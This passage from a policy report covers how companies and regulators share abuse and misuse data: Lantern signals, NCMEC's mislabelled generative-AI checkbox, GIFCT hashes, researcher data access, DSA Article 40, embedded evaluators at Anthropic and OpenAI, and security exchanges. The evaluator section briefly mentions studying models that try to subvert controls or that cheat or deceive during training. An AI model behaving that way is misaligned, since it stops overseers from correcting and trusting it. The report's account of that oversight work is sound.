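| Pieces of content acted on | 1,293 | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024 but acted on less than a third as many accounts, even though the number of companies reporting data rose from 10 to 26. One likely reason is that they shared 87% less account information. A web address or a hash can lead to an account, but a username identifies one directly. In a 2024 pilot, one company sent another the usernames of people it had confirmed were offering abuse material, and the recipient acted on 73.5% of them.

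The Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline in account signals. It also wants companies to share more recent events, because some signals concern activity that the recipients have already dealt with. The figures are too inconsistent to prove what caused the decline, since companies are still changing how they use signals and count results.

The Tech Coalition calls the 2025 figures a minimum, and there are good reasons to think companies took more action than they reported:

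- Reporting is voluntary, and some participants had only recently joined.
- The figures exclude what the original company did before it shared the signal.
- They also exclude matches with accounts that the recipient had already closed. In one Brazilian sextortion case, Roblox and Discord found several of these, which gave them more confidence in their earlier decisions.

One signal can lead to many accounts or to none, so dividing the number of accounts by the number of signals does not give a success rate. During the pilot, web addresses from the file-sharing company MEGA led Meta to remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts.

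The minimum number of actions may still exceed the number of offenders stopped, because a wrongly closed account counts as an action and an offender who opens five accounts may count five times. The 2025 report does not give the number of wrongful closures or successful appeals. Without those figures, the 31,504 accounts are evidence that companies use Lantern, but not of how accurately they use it or how much abuse it prevents.

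### AI signals without AI developers

Participants shared 5,641 signals related to AI-generated or AI-altered abuse material in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All were web addresses shared by social media companies. They most often led to "nudify" services, which use AI to create a naked picture from an ordinary one.

The Tech Coalition warns that its figures reflect what companies choose to share, not how common each kind of abuse is, so the seventeenfold rise does not mean that abuse rose seventeenfold. A link to a nudify service can help an app store or search engine remove the service, but it does not show what people typed into the service, whether it refused, or how they got around a refusal. An AI developer's misuse log could include this information, but no AI developer contributed to this category.

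That may change, as the Tech Coalition plans to recruit more AI companies and start a working group for them. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* lists OpenAI among the 35 current participants. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok commits to expanded child protection initiatives* that TikTok had announced a partnership with Lantern in September.

AI developers would have to decide what to contribute. They could share the account details of someone who tried to generate abuse material, or a hash of a file that person uploaded, much as social networks do. Sharing the person's prompts would help other developers understand the method, but anyone who obtained a list of prompts that worked could use it to generate abuse material.

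### Deletion, and the promise of researcher access

Lantern's retention policy requires companies to remove signals they no longer need for fighting child exploitation. The 2023 report lists factors that determine how long signals are kept, including the sensitivity of the data and the risk of harm from deleting it too early, but gives no number of days. A company can delete only the signals it uploaded, so a recipient that discovers a signal is wrong can send feedback but must rely on the uploader to remove it.

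Companies removed 44,210 signals from Lantern in 2025, including 24,905 hashes, 18,243 web addresses and 453 pieces of account information. Some had expired, and others were removed after further review because they no longer fit Lantern's purpose. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date of removal and the type of signal. This protects people whom a company wrongly suspected, but nobody can then use the central database to study what the mistakes had in common.

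The consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) examined these risks before the launch, at the Tech Coalition's request. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) warns that a signal loses context when it moves to another company. For example, one platform might flag every conversation containing a certain word, and the platform receiving the signal might not know how people were using the word. Several companies could then ban the same innocent person. BSR also found that some participants might act on signals without checking them.

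BSR thought the risk was greater for grooming than for abuse imagery, because companies and countries define grooming differently. Some people have accused gay and transgender people of grooming merely for discussing sexuality or gender with young people online. BSR feared that political pressure could lead American companies to ban material about transgender health in the name of child safety and then share signals about it. This would be function creep even if the companies believed they were protecting children.

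Lantern's common labels and manual reviews address part of this risk, but the labels cover some material that isn't illegal. After a pilot with American payment companies, Lantern also opened in May 2026 to financial institutions worldwide, which can receive signals but not contribute them. A wrongly suspected person could therefore lose access to payments as well as social media, which is why BSR reviewed the financial pilot further.

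One of BSR's 19 recommendations, rated medium priority, was that the Tech Coalition investigate outside audits and access for trusted researchers once Lantern was more established. The explanation printed beneath it describes how viewers report content on Twitch, apparently left over from another assessment, so the published document does not explain how researcher access might work.

In its response, the Tech Coalition said it had implemented nine of the recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It promised to "explore whether third party audits or trusted research access could be possible" within privacy law. Three years later, researchers still can't join Lantern, and neither can charities, governments or the police. The Tech Coalition's original reason for excluding them was that Lantern exists to help companies with their voluntary work. It did not announce researcher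 access or an independent audit in any headline on its news page from December 2025 to August 2026.

The Tech Coalition planned to invest $350,000 in independent studies of emerging harms, according to its *2025 Year in review*. It has also kept BSR involved, including for a review of AI-related signals. A grant can pay for interviews with victims or a survey of teenagers, but it does not let researchers test whether Lantern's signals are accurate. Researchers could be prosecuted for viewing abuse imagery, but they would not need to see any for this test. They could start with a random sample of account signals, with names removed, and the recipients' decisions on each.

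Government access is another reason for caution. BSR had warned that a central database would attract official requests, and in 2024 three participants told the Tech Coalition that they had received requests for information related to Lantern. Giving academics access to the database might create another route for such requests. This risk justifies strict access controls, but it is a weak argument against an audit that produces only error rates.

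### The checkbox that misled the public

The CyberTipline's 2025 reports show how misleading a badly described signal can be. American companies must report apparent abuse material when they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to search for it, partly for constitutional reasons. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, of which about 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024.

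More than 1.1 million of the AI-linked reports came from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned data intended for training AI models and found files that matched hashes of known abuse material. According to NCMEC, the reports contained nothing that investigators could use to find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the remaining reports as follows:

| What the other companies reported | Reports, at least |
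|---|---|
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with an abuse file through AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
| An AI connection, but too little detail to identify it | 133,000 |
| Users uploading a file and adding prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

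About 182,000 of the 1.5 million reports, or 12%, therefore concerned people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. That is still a serious problem, but a much smaller one than 1.5 million such reports would be.

People had already misread the figures for the first half of the year. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that companies had sent NCMEC 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline was about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". A Senate press release later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading rapidly. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported Amazon's statement that none of its reports involved AI-generated material.

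The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which, according to its technical documentation, meant that the company believed the file was AI-generated. But companies also ticked it when someone asked for abuse material in a text prompt or uploaded a known abuse image to an AI tool, and Amazon ticked it when it found known abuse images in training data. Pfefferkorn calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse material.

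She urged NCMEC to replace the checkbox with more precise options. NCMEC replied that it had begun a multi-year modernisation of its reporting system, but said that even a better form would depend on what companies chose to enter. Amazon had provided neither the files nor the hashes they matched. Pfefferkorn pointed out that the form also had no specific field for a perceptual hash or match number. Amazon could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding one sentence of explanation, as could NCMEC by publishing a breakdown sooner.

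Some of the Amazon reports probably involved no abuse material. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" that produced a high percentage of false positives. Accepting doubtful matches makes sense when a company is cleaning training data, because discarding an innocent picture does little harm. But the same matches burden an organisation that has to decide which child is in danger, so an error rate that is acceptable for cleaning data can be too high for shared reports.

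The checkbox has also caused undercounting. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports, while the companies had marked only about 11,000. The number of ticked boxes is therefore a poor measure of AI-generated material, because it includes reports that contain none and misses AI-generated files that companies didn't mark.

Other AI companies had similar problems. More than half of the 2025 reports from xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI lacked enough information to establish where the offence had occurred. NCMEC has since noted significant improvements by xAI and Amazon. OpenAI has proposed that reports to NCMEC include users' prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The prompts would help investigators distinguish a person who tried to generate abuse material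 from one who uploaded an existing file for another reason.

Developers that share misuse records would need to avoid the same mistake. A flag marked "fraud" could mean that a user asked for a phishing page, received one, or pasted in a suspicious message and asked whether it was genuine. Adding a few fields that record who supplied the material, whether the model complied, and whether a person checked the flag would prevent much of this confusion without revealing the conversation.

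### From 90 days to one year

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, also requires companies to preserve the contents of a CyberTipline report for one year, up from 90 days.

This gives the police more time. NCMEC has to review a report and refer it to the right agency, often abroad, before an investigator can ask the company for more evidence. Under the old rule, the company could have deleted the evidence by then.

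A company may keep the material beyond the required year, but only to prevent online child sexual exploitation or reduce its spread. It must also store the material in line with the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. The act sets no upper limit on the extension, so the purpose requirement is the main safeguard against indefinite storage.

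A similar rule for other misuse records would be easier to defend than a general permission to keep anything that might be useful. But the preservation rule applies only after a company has found and reported apparent abuse, not to every conversation a classifier flags. It also gives outside researchers no right to see the material.

The REPORT Act also changed the statistics by requiring companies to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking, as well as abuse imagery. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of trafficking by 323%, and NCMEC attributes part of the growth to the new requirement. A researcher who didn't know this might mistake the rise in reports for an equally large rise in crime.

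### The terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a hash database for terrorist and violent extremist material. Four technology companies founded the forum in 2017, and it had 39 members by the end of 2025. Anthropic joined in 2025, and X, one of the founders, left the same year.

A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash to the database, with a label but no user data. If another member finds a match, it decides under its own rules whether to remove the video. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or about six per item. Altered copies probably explain many of the extra hashes. Material connected with the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, accounts for 90,772 of the hashes.

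GIFCT's experience shows how a shared list can grow beyond its original purpose. At first its database covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT added recordings that attackers made of their own violence, and it later added their manifestos and branded propaganda. It now also labels content by behaviour. About 92% of the hashes have one of these labels, with "glorification of terrorist acts" accounting for three-quarters of them and imminent, credible threats for about 2%.

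The expansion had a sound reason, because a rule based only on the original list would have excluded the video by the Christchurch attacker, who did not belong to a listed group. But people may disagree about whether a video glorifies, documents or condemns an attack, whereas they can usually agree on whether a group is on a list. GIFCT acknowledges that its members' definitions of terrorism differ slightly, and says it has tried to limit the database to severe material on which they broadly agree.

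Outsiders have little evidence of how well this works. By the end of 2025, GIFCT members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes. Nearly all of that feedback supported the labels, but members did not choose those hashes at random, so this doesn't show that the other 98% are labeled correctly. Some members also delete the original material when their retention periods end, after which nobody can check the label. They may then remove the hash too, but GIFCT doesn't require it.

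In October 2025 the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy in the technology industry, held a discussion of these databases. Its *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) summarises the main concerns. Unclear definitions of terrorism can encourage the use of the databases beyond their original purpose, and governments may press companies to include material they dislike. Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to have their content wrongly removed. Companies may also destroy evidence by removing content, since a video that glorifies a killing can help identify the killer.

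Participants asked for a way to challenge wrong signals and for transparency reports that give more than aggregate figures. GIFCT requires its members to accept appeals, but a user who wins an appeal on one platform may still be flagged by the same hash on another. One participant argued that refusing to use hash databases would probably create larger human rights risks, especially for children. That is a strong argument for sharing hashes of material that trained people have examined, but it does not justify hiding the error rate.

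GIFCT has become more open. BSR credits it with gaining trust by consulting its critics and publishing detailed reports. GIFCT also funds an academic network at King's College London that published 120 short analyses in 2025 of how extremists use technology. But only GIFCT and member companies that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use the database.

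## What happened when platforms gave researchers data?

Social media companies have let outsiders study far more data than Lantern or the terrorism database makes available. Researchers learned much from it, but the companies made serious mistakes in the data and closed two of the most useful programs. EU law has since given some researchers a right to request data from large services, and that right will extend to ChatGPT from January 2027.

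### Twitter's archive of state propaganda

In October 2018 Twitter published more than 10 million tweets from accounts it attributed to influence operations. It linked 3,841 of the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American personas, and 770 to Iran. Anyone could download the files. Twitter used codes in place of names for accounts that had fewer than 5,000 followers, but researchers could apply for a version with the real names. By December 2021 it had released 37 datasets covering 17 countries and more than 200 million tweets.

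The archive resembled a published misuse log, since it consisted of banned accounts that Twitter's investigators had selected. The company could release it with little harm to privacy because the tweets had already been public, whereas prompts are almost never public.

Outside researchers used the archive to study the influence of Russian tweets on American voters, which Twitter could not have done alone. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched the Russian accounts with the Twitter feeds of about 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 election. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that there was no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

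In early 2019 Twitter also concluded that 228 of the accounts it had attributed to Russia belonged to a Venezuelan operation. Because the data were public, anyone who had analysed them could repeat the work without those accounts.

In December 2021 Twitter announced that it would stop publishing these datasets openly. It planned to give data to an approved group, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which would also study other kinds of rule-breaking. The consortium had barely started when Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Many of the employees responsible for it left, and the releases stopped. In 2023 Twitter also ended free access to the interface academics had used to collect tweets. That September the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters, and they described more than 100 studies they had cancelled, suspended or changed.

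### Social Science One and the missing Americans

Facebook announced Social Science One in April 2018, weeks after the public learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook would supply data, charitable foundations would provide funding, and academics led by Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford would oversee the choice of projects. Facebook would not be able to block publication.

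These were strong terms, but the data came late. Facebook struggled to carry out the plan while protecting its users' privacy, and by August 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. The main dataset arrived in February 2020. It contained estimates of how many people had seen, clicked or shared each of about 38 million web addresses, broken down by country, age and sex, and, for Americans, by political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to the numbers to protect individuals, a method called differential privacy.

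In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that data Facebook had given researchers did not match a report it had published on its most widely viewed content. Facebook then admitted that it had left out of the data about half of its American users, those whose activity did not show a clear political leaning.

An error like this distorts comparisons as well as totals. Suppose 1,000 Americans saw a partisan article and another 1,000 saw a recipe, and that 800 of the first group and 300 of the second had a clear political leaning. The dataset would count only those 800 and 300, so the article would look more than twice as popular as the recipe. Researchers had worked with the data for more than a year before Giglietto found the problem, and he found it only because he had a second set of figures to compare. Researchers who receive an AI developer's misuse log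 will seldom have other figures to check it against.

A later version of the data still supported valuable work. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined it with experiments to estimate how Facebook content had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They estimated that vaccine-skeptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged reduced willingness 46 times as much as the misinformation they had flagged, mostly because far more people saw it. They could not have found this from flagged items alone, so an AI developer that shared only flagged conversations would rule out the equivalent study.

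### CrowdTangle and its replacement

CrowdTangle, a live search tool that Facebook bought in 2016, let journalists, election monitors and later academics find public posts on Facebook and Instagram and count their likes, comments and shares. They did not need a new agreement with the company for each question, so they could follow a rumour while it was still spreading.

CrowdTangle's openness embarrassed Facebook. In 2020 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* began using the tool to publish daily lists of the links that drew the most engagement, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook's executives objected that engagement differs from reach, since people may see a post without reacting to it. They were right, but CrowdTangle didn't include data on reach, so outsiders couldn't use it. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in early 2022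 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election.

CrowdTangle's data had gaps too. Laura Edelson and colleagues at New York University used the tool to compare misinformation with other news around the 2020 election. In 2021 they reported that it was missing many posts from around the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. Facebook blamed a bug, which it said it had fixed.

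The Meta Content Library opened in 2023 and replaced CrowdTangle. It includes the text of comments and the view counts that executives had said outsiders needed. But researchers must apply through a data archive at the University of Michigan, which reviews their proposals, and they do most of their analysis inside a controlled online environment. Commercial newsrooms cannot get access. Posts also disappear from the library when Meta or the user deletes them. This is a particular problem for threat research because Meta deletes the posts of the influence operations it finds.

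Meta therefore improved the data while reducing the number of people who could use them. That trade-off may be reasonable for a two-year study, but it was a bad one for a local newspaper checking a false story about polling stations the day before a vote.

### The right to ask: Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) transferred some of these decisions to regulators. It gives researchers two routes to data from services that the European Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines because they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

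| | Vetted access, Article 40(4) | Public data, Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Researchers at a research organisation, after a regulator approves them | Also researchers at other nonprofits, without a regulator's approval |
| Data | Non-public data needed to study certain risks | What people can already see on the service |
| Permitted subjects | "Systemic" risks in the EU, and the company's measures against them | Systemic risks in the EU |

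The German university that wanted fraudsters' chats would have to use the first route. Its researchers would need to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they could protect the data. They would also have to explain why they needed these data for that long, and promise to publish the results free of charge. Fraud might qualify as a systemic risk, because the Act's categories include the spread of illegal content and harm to consumer protection.

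The university could apply through Germany's regulator, which would give an initial opinion. But the regulator in the country where the service has its European base makes the decision. For ChatGPT that is Ireland, as it is for Facebook, TikTok and X. The Irish regulator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the researchers, it sends the company a formal request.

The company may then ask for changes within 15 days, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

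The first of these grounds limits how much the right can help researchers get misuse records. A regulator cannot order a company to share conversations it has deleted, or never stored because a customer had zero data retention.

The vetted route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect, but it has begun to produce research. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above search results, harm media pluralism by drawing readers away from news sites.

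Enforcement has concerned public data, which is the simpler case. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to this data. X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public posts independently. Two months earlier, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. Companies that resist sharing public posts will probably resist sharing private chats even more.

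### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. This brought the total to 28 services, and the three new ones must comply by January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). ChatGPT could face fines if it does not comply, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The Commission relied on the companies' own user figures, PPC Land (2026) reported. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function.

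Most people use ChatGPT for more than search, but it is uncertain whether researchers can study those other uses. It can write a bank's text message, for example, without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine use the Commission's term "hybrid service" for ChatGPT and note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If regulators agreed, researchers could try to request data about misuse of the chatbot and about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Otherwise, their right to data might cover little beyond how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

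The public-data route will help less because chats are private. Even if a vetted request for chats succeeded, privacy law would still be a problem. OpenAI would have a stronger legal basis for sharing them if EU law required it to, but the US Stored Communications Act has no exception for a European regulator's request. Aggregated figures, such as how often reviewers uphold fraud flags, would be easier to obtain.

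### Donation, reports or direct access

Researchers had proposed ways to study chatbot use before any regulator could require access. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, described a "use case information gap", in which AI companies let outsiders test what their products could do but did not reveal what people did with them. Google, for example, stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions after researchers found that chatbots often answered them incorrectly. Without usage data, outsiders could not tell whether the restriction kept more people from false answers than from useful ones.

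The paper sets out three options:

- Users donate their own chat histories. This raises few privacy concerns, but donors may differ from other users.
- Companies publish statistics on how people use their products in areas such as health care and education. Readers then depend on the company's methods and on its choice of what to count.
- Companies give researchers direct access to logs, or run searches for them. Researchers would learn the most this way, but privacy risks are highest, and Nicholas accepts that technical protections may not reduce them enough to justify it.

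Researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had already argued for letting users donate their chats in Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming*. They preferred donation partly because researchers can survey donors and link what they type to their age, attitudes and behaviour. Researchers can collect chats without a company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension, but this misses most phone use, excludes people who find the extension too difficult to install and may expose researchers to legal threats. A simple donation option inside the chatbot would attract a broader sample.

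The NYU researchers also thought chats raised fewer privacy problems than social media feeds, because a feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to join the study. This is only partly true, because chatbot users paste in emails from colleagues and describe their relatives' illnesses, and those colleagues and relatives haven't agreed to join either.

They argued that cooperating was in companies' own interest. If outsiders can only test chatbots for failures, the public will mostly hear about their failures. Evidence of ordinary use would show how common those failures are.

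Companies have made the most progress in publishing statistics. Anthropic has issued regular reports on the economic uses of Claude since early 2025, and in September 2025 OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use with a Harvard economist, which used software to classify messages so that researchers did not have to read them. These studies describe ordinary use, while information about misuse still comes mainly from the companies' threat reports, which don't show what share of all use is misuse. ChatGPT users can also download their histories and give the file to a researcher, though that is less convenient than the "Share your data with researchers" option that Nicholas proposed.

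Researchers cannot rely on donated chats to study misuse. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, 100 of them for fraud, and 1% of users donate their chats. If fraudsters donated as readily as everyone else, researchers would receive 10,000 chat histories and expect one to come from a fraudster. If fraudsters were a tenth as willing, researchers would probably receive none from them. A fraudster who did take part could delete the incriminating chats first.

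The Allen Institute for AI gave people free access to a chatbot if they agreed to let the institute publish their conversations, and in 2024 it released a million of these conversations as WildChat. Automated tools labelled more than a tenth of users' messages toxic, even though the users had agreed to publication. But someone planning bank fraud has little reason to use a chatbot whose operator intends to publish users' conversations.

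Donated data could be more useful for studying developers' mistakes. A security tester who was wrongly banned has good reason to give researchers her chats and the ban notice. Some guilty users would also volunteer and claim to be innocent, but a collection of disputed bans would still contain cases that developers' threat reports are unlikely to include.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

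In autumn 2026 two developers gave outsiders much deeper access than any of these proposals had led to. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had admitted a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

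These evaluators mainly study how the models behave, rather than how customers abuse them. The table draws on announcements by the companies and evaluators, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also draws on OpenAI's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

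| Evaluator | Main subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools and conversations with staff |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls | Models, training data, test results, flagged model behaviour |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
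| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests, and transcripts from training and testing |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training problems visible inside the model | The model's internal workings |

The "monitoring records" and "flagged behaviour" at OpenAI concern a model that cheats or deceives during training or internal use, not misuse by customers. Customers' flagged conversations are not among the materials listed for any of the OpenAI pilots.

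Anthropic's arrangement with METR is less clear. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms and gives customer data as an example of what the company can make METR redact. This implies that METR's staff might come across such data, but not that they are allowed to search flagged chats for their own research. If they found something in those chats, Anthropic could stop them from publishing the details.

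### Reasons for keeping control

If AI developers shared misuse logs on similar terms, they would decide which data outsiders see, who those outsiders are, and when the arrangement ends.

A company that controls the data can affect research even when it does not interfere with the conclusions. For a study of the 2020 American election, Meta's staff analysed users' data together with outside academics, who had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, judged the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". The academics often had to know what data to ask for, whereas Meta's employees already knew what existed.

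OpenAI's recent pilots have the same weakness. Transluce may ask for more material during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but argued they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

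The rules on publication have improved. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. METR (2026) disclosed in June 2026 that OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but Apollo Research's agreement does not let it do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic likewise gave up any veto over METR's findings, although it decides what falls within the categories it can redact.

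In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, which researchers using Twitter and Facebook data usually could not do when data failed to arrive. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the evidence they cannot see.

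The companies have serious reasons for these limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious users and that some, such as details of its training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI has defended its reviews as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. Nicholas adds that competitors could use leaked conversations to copy a model cheaply, and that a company may fear what others could learn about its customers from its logs. The Cambridge Analytica affair is the best argument for caution, because that leak began with a researcher's access.

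Most of these reasons justify vetting researchers and making them work on secure systems, but they do much less to justify letting the company choose its own examiners or end the work when it becomes inconvenient. A regulator could check researchers' security, as Article 40 requires, and an outside reviewer could decide whether a passage really contained a trade secret. Fear of embarrassment doesn't justify withholding evidence of crime, though it may influence a company more than the other reasons when it is about to publish its own threat report.

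Nobody has yet settled what should replace the companies' discretion. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that social ties between the two organisations would disqualify some METR staff if this were a financial audit. Anthropic has compared METR's role with that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

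## How do security exchanges work, and do AI developers have one?

American banks began exchanging technical details of attacks in 1999, usually without revealing what the attackers had taken or from whom. Six large AI developers have had their own exchange since March 2025. It mainly covers attacks on their models and a few extreme dangers, so it leaves out much ordinary fraud and propaganda. Outside researchers cannot use it.

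The banks warn each other about attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). An ISAC is usually a nonprofit that companies in one industry pay to join. It collects reports of attacks from its members and passes the useful details to the other members.

### From one bank's intrusion to another bank's search

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies produce these reports, using an example that could happen at any bank. An employee opens a PDF attached to a plausible email. A script in the file downloads malware, which contacts a server the attacker controls and scans the internal network. The malware then enters a database through a known software flaw called Log4Shell and sends out gigabytes of data through an uncommon port, one of the numbered channels computers use for network traffic.

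Three of the bank's security tools each record part of this. Their records contain internal addresses and machine names, so the bank can't send them out as they are. An analyst first has to separate the attacker's traces from normal activity and match the behaviour to a shared catalogue such as MITRE ATT&CK. She then removes anything that identifies the bank, its staff or its customers, and converts the result into a standard format, most commonly STIX, that other companies' software can read.

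| Detail of the intrusion | In the shared record? |
|---|---|
| Address of the attacker's server | Yes |
| Hash of the PDF | Yes |
| The Log4Shell flaw and the uncommon port | Yes |
| Address that sent the email | Usually, unless it belongs to another victim |
| Employee's name and email address | No |
| Names of the bank's machines | No |
| The stolen data | No |

The ISAC passes the record to its members, and a second bank searches its own traffic for connections to the attacker's server. If it finds one, it knows which machine to investigate first. If it finds none, it can block the server before anyone opens the PDF. Either way, it learns almost nothing about the first bank's employees or customers.

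An AI developer could already send banks an indicator such as the address of the fake bank page in the earlier example. But the address would not help another developer recognise the requests the man used to build the page. The other developer would need his prompts or a good description of them.

### Labels for who may read a record

The sender also attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains the protocol and issued the current version in 2022.

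| Label | Who may see the record |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients, if they need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The bank might put a green label on the address of the attacker's server and a red label on its notes about how it traced the attacker. The labels have no legal force of their own. Members mostly respect them because anyone who leaks a red record is unlikely to receive another.

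A developer could use the same labels for misuse records. It might mark a prompt that defeats its safeguards "amber+strict" and mark the number of accounts that tried it "clear". Academics could receive "green" records if the sender considered them part of the community, but they could not publish those records. To publish, they would need at least the main results in a version marked "clear".

### Do members learn anything new in time?

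An exchange is useful only if it gives members information they would not have found soon enough themselves. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared the paid feeds of two leading threat-intelligence vendors. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the vendors' indicators overlapped for the 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other.

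The small overlap suggests that each vendor sees only a fraction of what an attacker does and could learn a lot from the others. It might also mean that some indicators were wrong, or that the vendors disagreed about who belonged to each group.

Shared information can also arrive too late. Harm Griffioen, Tim Booij and Christian Doerr studied 24 free feeds and reported in 2020 that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. An attacker who changed servers every week would be using a different one by then. The researchers also found that blocking the listed addresses could cut off many innocent websites, because several sites can share one address.

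The best evidence on a large sharing community comes from the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members. In 2022 Bouwman and another team reported that its blocklist mostly repeated what industry sources already had. An automated quality check kept out false positives but also rejected many of the members' own discoveries. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the listed domains concerned COVID-19, but these were the most useful part of the list. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged only 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list.

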